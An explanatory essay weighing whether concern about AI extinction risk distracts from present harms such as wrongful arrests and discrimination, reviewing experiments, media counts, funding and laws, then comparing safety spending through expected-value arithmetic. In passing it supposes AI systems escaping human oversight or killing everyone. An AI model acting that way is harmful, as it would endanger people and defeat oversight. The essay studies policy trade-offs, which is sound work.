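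The strongest version of the argument is that attention is limited. A newspaper has few reporters who understand AI, and a parliament has few days a year for technology bills, so time spent on superintelligence leaves less for present harms. This holds even if extinction is possible and nobody is lying about the risk. The people who lose out are those such as Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match, while the benefit is speculative. Companies may also prefer to talk about extinction because nobody can sue them over harm that hasn't occurred.

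The claim that attention to superintelligence draws effort away from present harms needs evidence that those harms receive less effort than they would have if nobody had talked about extinction. That comparison is hard to make. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI one year, 60 of them on present harms, and 200 the next year, 90 of them on present harms. Critics can say that the share fell from 60 to 45 per cent, and their opponents can say that the number rose by half, but we can't infer from either figure how many stories on present harms the paper would have run without the talk of extinction.

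### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into four effects that talk of existential risk supposedly has, plus a further premise that these effects distract from present harms. They answer each one:

- Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms.
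- It helps technology executives to dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation. Executives were prominent among the people who signed the 2023 statement, but so were academics and others with no such interest. Powerful industries usually get a hearing anyway, and tobacco and energy companies used theirs to play dangers down.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future. There is limited evidence that they do this consistently. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and Google took the feature offline. Frightening the public would also be a risky way to avoid regulation.
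- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, did the opposite. He signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

The replies about causation are persuasive, especially the first, but those that rest on a single example are weaker. Google's response to the Gemini pictures shows that a company will act on a present harm when the harm brings it widespread ridicule, but not that it will act on harms few people notice. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. This doesn't make the replies wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from other sources.

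Swoboda and colleagues say that attention is not always zero-sum, though they concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing prejudice from training data helps against discrimination, but on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to prevent a takeover. The size of such trade-offs may depend on whether critics think the scarce resource is public concern, news coverage, money or lawmakers' time.

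### Does worry run out?

Psychologists call the idea that one fear drives out another the "finite pool of worry." Most tests of it concern climate change. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal found that concern about the climate fell in the United States and Europe when economies weakened after 2008, as the idea predicts. The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test, and two studies from that period found little support for the idea. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found that their views on climate change had barely moved. Matthew Sisco and colleagues, who studied the United States, Italy and China, also found that worry about the virus did not reduce worry about the climate. But they found that people paid less attention to the climate, which suggests that people can stay just as worried about a problem while reading and talking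 about it less.

The most direct test of this question for AI is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments between February and June 2024, they randomly assigned a total of 10,800 people to four groups. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would not differ between groups.

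Participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also judged how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. But people still considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected people's ratings of present harms.

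| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 fits the distraction argument, but it was just short of the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and about three of those would look significant by chance even if all were false. Only the rise of 0.18, which goes against the distraction argument, was clearly significant after the correction.

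The fall did not recur in Study 3, which was larger, so it was probably a fluke. It could still have been real for some people, since half of Study 2's participants were British and all of Study 3's were American. Participants also rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind in Study 2, but all of the statements in Study 3.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which a frightening headline makes people care less about fraud or bias, but they can't show how institutions respond. Participants saw only five headlines in one sitting, which is much less exposure than weeks of front pages. They could also rate every danger as serious, whereas an editor choosing a lead story or a minister choosing which bill to introduce has to leave something out.

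Belief in catastrophe may also influence people less than critics fear. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53 per cent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Of those who had used chatbots, 85 per cent found them at least somewhat helpful.

### What the news covers

The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that stories about extinction divert attention from discrimination, inequality and AI's use of energy and water. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* mentions her work but adds that coverage as a whole is led by industry, according to several studies. If so, product announcements may take more space from present harms than doomsday stories do.

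In the counts available up to mid-2026, extinction was a minor theme. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51 per cent covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and 33 per cent covered legal harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risk appeared in 7 per cent, but environmental harm appeared in only 2 per cent, a comparison that favours the critics. The 7 and 2 per cent figures are rough, because a language model sorted the articles and put about 15 per cent of a test sample in plainly wrong categories.

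The same researchers used a different set of categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers news from six countries. In American outlets, 20 per cent of articles about AI's harms dealt with discrimination or toxic content, and another 20 per cent with failures and dangers of AI systems themselves, a category that includes both ordinary malfunctions and extinction.

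Business news shows a similar pattern. Shen (2026) found in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* that articles mentioning both AI and risk grew from 0.31 per cent of the *Wall Street Journal*'s output in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025. Shen extracted the recurring themes and matched them to a standard list of AI risks. They fell under privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and social and environmental harm. None matched discrimination or the category that includes loss of control. Because the method blends many articles into each theme, it can miss subjects that come up only occasionally.

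*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) has more recent figures. Sanchis's firm, CARMA, measures media coverage for companies' public relations departments. It analysed 6,006 articles from 45 markets published between January and June 2026. It also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 markets, who could name as many serious risks as they liked.

| Risk | Share of coverage of AI risks | People who call it serious |
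|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 20% | 45% |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 19% | 46% |
| Cybercrime and fraud | 18% | 51% |
| Loss of privacy, surveillance | 15% | 43% |
| AI beyond human oversight | 13% | 40% |
| Autonomous weapons | 8% | 36% |
| Bias and discrimination | 5% | 20% |
| Help with making dangerous materials | 1% | 22% |

Gebru, Hanna and Bender have reason to complain that the press neglects discrimination. But most of the coverage was about jobs, misinformation and fraud, which are also present harms. Sanchis also reports that loss of human oversight was the leading risk in 2025 coverage but then fell behind several others. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American dailies, likewise finds that they emphasise everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

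### Where the money comes from

Work on catastrophic AI risk and work on present harms often have different donors. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long paid for work on catastrophic AI risk, offered about $40 million for technical safety research. That October ten other foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme on AI's effects on work, education, culture, democracy and security. Ford and MacArthur had also helped Gebru start her institute in 2021.

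These are single announcements, so they don't show which cause receives more in total, but they do make it less likely that one simply displaces the other. Open Philanthropy also gives heavily to global health, so if its donors stopped worrying about AI, they might well buy malaria nets rather than fund lawsuits over facial recognition. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who found that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving money as concern about extinction grew.

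Displacement is more plausible inside one organisation with one budget. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not focus on freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, objected that the new remit left out bias. This is close to what the critics describe, although the government still included some present harms, under a narrower idea of which were serious. It gave the institute a team to work on criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child abuse images.

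AI companies could make the same trade without outsiders noticing, for example by moving ten researchers from discrimination testing to alignment. Companies seldom publish safety budgets detailed enough to show such a move, so the donors' figures are weak evidence about effort at the companies, where much of the work happens.

### Lawmakers' time

American laws passed in 2025 suggest that fear of extinction does not dominate legislators' attention. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted that year. Most concerned existing uses of AI, and only a few dealt with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. In May 2025 the United States also made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

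Counting laws is a crude measure, because one strong law can matter more than many weak ones. Laws against present harms do fail or stall, but usually for reasons more ordinary than fear of superintelligence. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems, then postponed it in August 2025 after businesses complained that complying would be difficult and expensive. Their resistance explains the delay better than public fear of superintelligence.

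The critics have a better case about international meetings, where an agenda has room for only a few subjects and more time for one means less for another. Britain devoted its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 largely to dangers from the most advanced systems. More than a hundred civil society groups and individuals called it a missed opportunity because it left out people whom AI was already affecting. France gave much more room to jobs, investment and the public interest at the summit it held in February 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called that summit a missed opportunity too, because he thought it had neglected the risks of powerful AI.

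### The surge of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher at Anthropic, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

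Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million views for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Politicians responded within about two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

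The size of the reaction is poor evidence that Coxon is right. Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", which can spread true warnings as easily as false ones because repetition alone makes a claim seem more plausible.

Critics soon complained about the coverage. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, argues that the hasty adoption of badly made AI could kill people on a large scale, but that the technology industry had persuaded the press to write about doomsday instead. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, finds that the coverage offered few answers, and Forlini (2026) criticizes Coxon for not telling the public what to do. These are fair criticisms of what journalists and Coxon said, but they don't show what journalists would have written about in those weeks if he had stayed in his job.

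The best available figures measure the mood of media coverage. Doglu (2026), in *AI Reputation in Media*, reports that CARMA reviewed 3,481 articles from July to September and found fear in 38 per cent and excitement in 32 per cent, the first time fear had exceeded excitement. In the first half of the year, the firm had found fear in 25 per cent and excitement in 31 per cent. But the fear figure includes fear of losing a job, and only about three weeks of the quarter came after Coxon's resignation. To test for displacement, researchers would need to count stories about fraud, wrongful arrests or pollution in the weeks before and after 8 September. Until someone does, Mollick could be right about that autumn, even though extinction was a minor theme in the earlier counts.

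Anger about data centres is one hint that attention to superintelligence does not displace concern about present harms. American opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, months before the surge. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that in July people protested against them across the country, and an open letter called for control over the pace of AI development. By September, polls by Gallup and by the *Economist* and YouGov found at least 71 per cent of Americans opposed to a data centre in their area. Lichtenberg suggests that this anger gave Coxon a public ready to believe the worst of AI companies. If so, a present harm helped to draw attention to a possible catastrophe. The only evidence for this is the order of events, but the two concerns clearly grew at the same time for much of the year.

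### Who gains when people dismiss catastrophe?

Anyone who says that fear of extinction distracts from present harms has to consider Lauwaert's reverse claim, that attention to present harms distracts from the larger danger. Both claims have the same logical form and equally little evidence. For example, a legislator who spends a year on deepfakes has less time for rules on the most advanced models. Extinction's 7 per cent share of coverage does not prove that the risk is neglected.

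Companies can also profit from dismissing the risk of catastrophe. While Nick Clegg was in charge of global affairs at Meta, which was spending billions on AI, he said that current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported that Silicon Valley executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into a political fund to support the industry. The Center organised the 2023 extinction statement, so it has a side in this dispute, but the fund does exist. One of the fund's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on catastrophic risks.

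Motives can make a warning more or less credible. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that only large firms can afford to follow. That may be true of some executives, but it fits Coxon badly, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he gave up his equity to leave. His sacrifice is evidence that he means what he says, though sincere people are often wrong.

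A company's response to a particular bill is a better guide to its interests than its general statements, because the company can work out what the bill would cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the extinction statement in 2023, but a year later OpenAI opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom later vetoed.

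## How can a small chance of catastrophe be weighed against harms already happening?

Suppose a country of 340 million people has $10 billion to spend on making AI safer, and officials have two proposals. A hospital programme would certainly save 2,000 lives by correcting AI systems that misdiagnose patients. A catastrophe programme would fund tests and controls on the most powerful AI systems, lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by 1 in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative.

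The catastrophe programme saves 340 million × 1/10,000 = 34,000 lives in expectation, 17 times as many as the hospital programme. That figure is an average over possible futures. In 9,999 out of 10,000 of them the programme changes nothing, and in the remaining one it saves all 340 million people.

### How doubt changes the answer

Nobody can measure a reduction of 1 in 10,000 in the chance of something that has never happened. The two programmes are equal if the true reduction is 2,000 / 340 million, or about 1 in 170,000. The choice therefore depends on whether the 1 in 10,000 estimate is more than 17 times too high.

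An error of that size is easy to make, because the estimate comes from multiplying a guess at the chance of catastrophe by a guess at the share of that risk the programme would remove.

| Chance of catastrophe | Share of the risk removed | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 170,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 34,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 3,400 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 340 |

The catastrophe programme is still the better choice if officials are ten times too optimistic about one of their two guesses, but a much worse one if they are ten times too optimistic about both. Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by far more than a factor of ten.

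The catastrophe programme can be better than the hospital programme even if it probably won't work. Suppose officials think there is only a 10 per cent chance that it works as promised, and that otherwise it does nothing. It still saves 3,400 lives in expectation. But it might do harm, for example by giving developers false confidence in a dangerous system. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 6 per cent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, the expected saving falls to 1,360 lives, and the hospital programme is better.

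### What governments pay to prevent a death

Governments already put a price on small changes in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. They estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

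At that price, the hospital programme is worth $23.6 billion and the catastrophe programme $401 billion. Each is worth more than the $10 billion it costs, so under ordinary cost-benefit analysis the government should find another $10 billion and do both. It should choose the catastrophe programme over the hospital programme only if it can afford just one.

Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to real policies. They consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since that would be at least five-ninths of humanity, they calculate the benefit to Americans as follows:

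1. Each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation across 330 million people.
2. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Governments value later benefits less than immediate ones. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, a discount rate of 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

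The package passes the test without counting benefits to foreigners or future generations. But this result depends on the 0.1-point estimate, which Shulman and Thornley defend mainly by calling it a low bar. On their cautious assumptions, the package would fail if the true figure were below about 0.06. They think 0.5 is more realistic.

The calculation is also of little use for judging AI spending specifically, because AI safety and governance account for no more than $10 billion of the package. On the same assumptions, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 15 in a million. This threshold is much easier to meet, though nobody knows whether the spending would meet it.

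The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied AI alone and reached much larger sums. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person who divides income between ordinary consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending to reduce it rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of one year's consumption. A value of $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so a country should spend about 1.8 per cent of its national income (GDP) on reducing the risk.

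The main version of Jones's model assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with other parameter values, the best share averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the rest. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

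The 15.8 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind it. Spending a year's GDP, about $86,000 per person, would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. The figure appears to come from comparing the benefits of ten years' spending with the cost of one. On the same assumptions, the first $10 billion would lower the risk by about 1 in a million and save fewer than 400 expected lives, so a government that accepted those assumptions should choose the hospital programme. Jones may still be right that countries spend too little, because the first safety measures could be far more effective than his formula assumes.

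The economist Danial Lashkari raised a different difficulty when he discussed the paper at a conference. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that most proposals for making AI safer also change how companies develop it. A government therefore can't simply buy safety separately from AI development, and making AI safer may slow progress.

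### Counting future generations

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that multiplying a loss by its probability doesn't determine how large the loss of humanity's future would be. Under longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority now, that loss is enormous. Bostrom's 2013 estimate of at least 10^16 future lives would make the catastrophe programme worth 10^16 / 10,000, or a trillion lives. The programme would be worth more than the hospital programme even if it lowered the risk by only 1 in 5 trillion. Bostrom (2003) argued that for a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years.

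Many people reject the moral premise because they think it is good to make people happy but see no loss in failing to create happy people. On their view, the trillion future lives don't count, but the 34,000 still do, since extinction would also kill everyone alive. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* argues that even fairly small reductions in the risk could be highly cost-effective for those who care only about people already alive.

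Shulman and Thornley object on political grounds that voters would remove a government that took the longtermist numbers literally, because it would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley would rather the government add to its spending whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans gave an average of $5 a year, the government would have $1.65 billion a year for projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

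In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully, but challenges the arithmetic. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives requires humanity to survive for a billion years. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about 2 in a million in every century, whereas many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent.

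If the risk stays high, preventing extinction now mostly gives humanity a few more centuries. A post by Thorstad for the Oxford Uehiro Centre gives a simple formula for a programme that lowers the risk only in this century:

expected lives saved = reduction in risk × lives per century / risk per century

With Bostrom's billion people in each century and a risk of 20 per cent, the catastrophe programme saves (1/10,000) × 1 billion / 0.2 = 500,000 lives, not a trillion. Surprisingly, the formula implies that people who think the future is very dangerous should value a one-off reduction in risk less than optimists do.

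The future population may also be smaller than Bostrom supposed. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which women have an average of 1.66 children, so the population shrinks and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. A 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a future of that size is worth at most 2 to 3 million lives.

These corrections don't reverse the result in the example, because 500,000 is still 250 times 2,000. They matter more when the alternative is very cheap. One version of an estimate put the cost of a $250 billion programme against biological threats at $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. Thorstad reworked it, assuming a 20 per cent risk per century and a benefit confined to this century, and the cost rose to between $60,000 and $3.1 million. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

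*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), argues that Thorstad's case lowers the estimate too little to matter. The risk might fall almost to zero for good, perhaps because advanced AI would protect people from everything else. If there is a 10 per cent chance that such safety is possible, and a 10 per cent chance that humanity would survive long enough to reach it, the trillion lives shrink by a factor of 100, to 10 billion. This is a good reply to anyone certain that the risk will stay high, but the case for the catastrophe programme now rests mainly on a 1 per cent chance of a future nobody has experienced.

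### When tiny probabilities take over

If a large enough promised benefit can outweigh any doubt, a government could end up paying for nonsense. Suppose an inventor asks for the same $10 billion to build a device that has a 1 in a trillion chance of saving 10^16 future lives. That is 10,000 lives in expectation, five times as many as the hospital programme would save. A rival could then win the money by promising to save 10^20. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets a man's wallet by promising him an enormous reward. The philosopher Patrick Lin makes the same complaint about AI in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), warning that very large losses will "break the formula" however remote they are.

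One solution is to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as 1 in 100,000. The catastrophe programme would still count, because it lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000. But officials could divide it into 20 projects, each costing $500 million and lowering the risk by 1 in 200,000. Under the rule, they would then ignore every project, although together the projects lower the risk as much as the original programme. Officials can avoid this by judging related projects together, but then the answer depends on which projects they decide are related.

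Another solution is to trust a promise less as it gets bigger, just as a sensible investor trusts an offer of 1,000 per cent interest less than one of 5 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the probability would have to fall at least as fast as the promised value rises, and that if there is even a small chance it doesn't, the expected value is still enormous. He adds that the future might contain infinite value, but a commenter on his post pointed out that this undermines his own method. If one option has some chance of leading to infinite value, so does every other option, so their expected values are all infinite and can't be used to rank them.

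Nobody has a fully satisfactory rule for such cases, but societies can assess the catastrophe programme without one. An American's chance of dying on the road in a given year is also about 1 in 10,000, and governments spend heavily to reduce it. Most people would agree that a change of this size matters if it is real. But the evidence for the road figure is far better, because officials can count the deaths.

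### Precaution and the worst case

The precautionary principle is one way to decide without reliable probabilities. In its strict form, it forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this would forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, whose smoke also kills people.

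Sunstein does accept a narrower rule. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he argues that maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, can make sense when officials cannot assign probabilities, one possible outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it would not require giving up too much. Critics of maximin, such as the economist John Harsanyi, object that it can make people give up large and likely benefits to avoid a remote danger, but Sunstein's conditions answer much of this objection.

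Maximin has nothing to say about the worked example, because everyone might die whichever programme the government chose. Lashkari suggests a more flexible version, in which officials consider a range of probabilities and choose the option that does best under the worst of them. Here the answer depends on what they are unsure about:

- They know that the catastrophe programme would remove 1 per cent of the risk, but the risk could be anywhere from 0.01 to 5 per cent. The worst case is 5 per cent. The programme would then save 170,000 expected lives, so the rule favours it.
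- They know that the risk is 1 per cent, but the programme might remove any share of it from nothing to 1 per cent. The worst case is that it removes nothing, so the rule favours the hospital programme.

Both kinds of doubt are reasonable, so a worst-case rule doesn't free officials from having to judge which probabilities are plausible.

Delaying AI as a precaution may also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. Everyone alive will eventually die, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. Suppose people can expect another 40 years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it is built safely. Even if building it carried a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, remaining life expectancy would rise from 40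 years to 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years.

Nearly every outcome in that calculation is a disaster, which shows that an average is a poor guide to whether a gamble is acceptable. In Bostrom's fuller models, extra years can matter less to someone who already has many, and safety research can make waiting worthwhile. Accepting a high risk is still often the best choice in these models, and in many of them the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

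This is far from a 10-million-year delay. Bostrom's 2003 figure includes everyone who might ever live, whereas his 2026 paper covers only people who already exist. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he also cautioned that other important factors would affect the best overall timing.

The argument for speed also depends on how much AI would add to what people could achieve without it. In 2024 Jones modelled how much extinction risk people should accept in return for very fast growth. As *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises his result, the growth is worth the risk only if extra income remains very valuable to people who are already rich, or if AI greatly lengthens lives. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which extends the model, finds that the case for accepting a high risk weakens if the economy can also grow by other means.

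A one-year pause in AI development could easily do more harm than good if it lowered the risk of catastrophe only slightly. In a country the size of the United States, with about 340 million people, about 3 million die each year. Suppose the pause lowered the chance of everyone there dying by 1 in 10,000, saving 34,000 expected lives. If it also delayed medical advances that would have prevented more than about 1 per cent of that year's deaths, it would lead to more deaths than it prevented. A pause that lowered the risk by 1 in 100 would save 3.4 million expected lives, more than the number who die in a year from all causes.

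### How low should the bar be?

In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He is concerned more with when people may dismiss a danger than with how much to spend on it. An emergency room admits many people with harmless chest pain because sending home one person with a heart attack is so much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on which error is more serious.

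The same principle follows from expected loss. Because 340 million lives are at stake, the catastrophe programme needs to lower the probability of disaster by only 6 in a million to match the hospital programme. If the disaster would kill 3.4 million people instead, the catastrophe programme would have to lower the probability by about 600 in a million.

Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals could fail in the cold. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while some of its engineers thought the chance was about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a much stricter limit based on airline safety. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he regards that rate as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk to the whole species.

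He mainly criticizes *Nature*'s 2023 editorial against talk of doomsday, which he thinks dismissed some of the field's leading scientists without the expertise to show that they were wrong. He answers the objection that the probabilities are guesses by saying that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either. He also considers the objection that a low bar would let any far-fetched fear stop any project. He replies that people must consider who is giving the warning, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

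Price makes a convincing case for investigating the danger, but spending $10 billion requires more evidence. Even if the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, a particular programme may have almost no chance of preventing it. His airline standard is also too strict to use alone. If people die because of the delay, waiting until the risk is below 1 in 10 million could lead to more deaths than it prevents. But he does show that it would be wrong to dismiss the catastrophe programme just because the catastrophe seems unlikely.

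### Claims that expected loss leaves out

An expected-loss calculation counts 34,000 expected lives the same as 34,000 patients with names, but most people don't. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the public would send money to save one six-year-old girl who needed an operation, but would hardly notice if a lower hospital budget caused a few more deaths. This difference could simply be a bias, since the unnamed patients are just as real.

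Some philosophers think it reflects a genuine duty. They compare what each person could reasonably demand, instead of adding everyone's claims together. A patient who will die without the hospital programme is asking for her life, while a citizen who wants the catastrophe programme is asking for a 1 in 10,000 increase in the chance of survival. The patient's claim is much stronger, and on this view many weak claims cannot outweigh it.

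The best reply is to ask what people would choose before anyone knew who the patients were. The hospital programme would then give each citizen a 2,000 in 340 million chance of being saved, or 1 in 170,000. The catastrophe programme would give each citizen a 1 in 10,000 chance, so everyone would prefer it. This reply works well if the AI systems misdiagnose people at random, but not if everyone can already see that the victims will come mainly from one poor district, because the other citizens then know they are safe from misdiagnosis.

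In that case, fairness gives the government another reason to help. Some philosophers hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. The hospital programme would win if the government gave the patients' lives more than 17 times the usual weight. The public body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund multiplies the health gains of the most severely ill patients by at most 1.7. Giving priority to the worst off doesn't always favour caution about AI. In Bostrom's models, it shortens the best timeline for superintelligence.

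A government also has a special responsibility for harm that it is itself causing. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used an automated system that unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion in welfare debts from over 400,000 people. The government could not have excused this by showing that the money would do more good elsewhere. If the government in the example runs the hospitals that use the faulty AI, it should fix the systems or stop using them, even if the catastrophe programme would save more lives. Thorstad mentions a related view, that duties to repair past wrongs may come before duties to improve the far future.

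But people can also wrong others by exposing them to a risk. A company that builds an AI system with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is exposing people to that risk now, even if nobody has died. A government that pays for the system or permits it shares the responsibility. The duty not to cause harm therefore applies to both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. It gives priority to present harms only when the government is causing them and has no comparable part in creating that risk.

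### Where the next dollar does most

All these comparisons treat the $10 billion as a single payment, but governments can usually divide their money. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, told Conn that attention should be proportional to its expected usefulness rather than to the size of the risk. A smaller problem may deserve more money if people know how to solve it.

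Later spending usually achieves less than earlier spending. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe, which makes the total risk 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an escape, removing half a percentage point of risk. Better monitoring would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, which on its own would also remove half a point. But once the laboratories are safer, only half a point of risk remains, so monitoring removes a quarter of a point.

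The table divides each programme in the worked example into five payments of $2 billion. The last column shows the catastrophe programme if it is 17 times less effective than expected, which makes the two programmes equal overall.

| Payment | Lives saved by the hospital programme | Expected lives saved by the catastrophe programme | Expected lives if it is 17 times less effective |
|---|---|---|---|
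| First $2 billion | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,176 |
| Second | 500 | 8,000 | 471 |
| Third | 300 | 4,000 | 235 |
| Fourth | 150 | 1,500 | 88 |
| Fifth | 50 | 500 | 29 |

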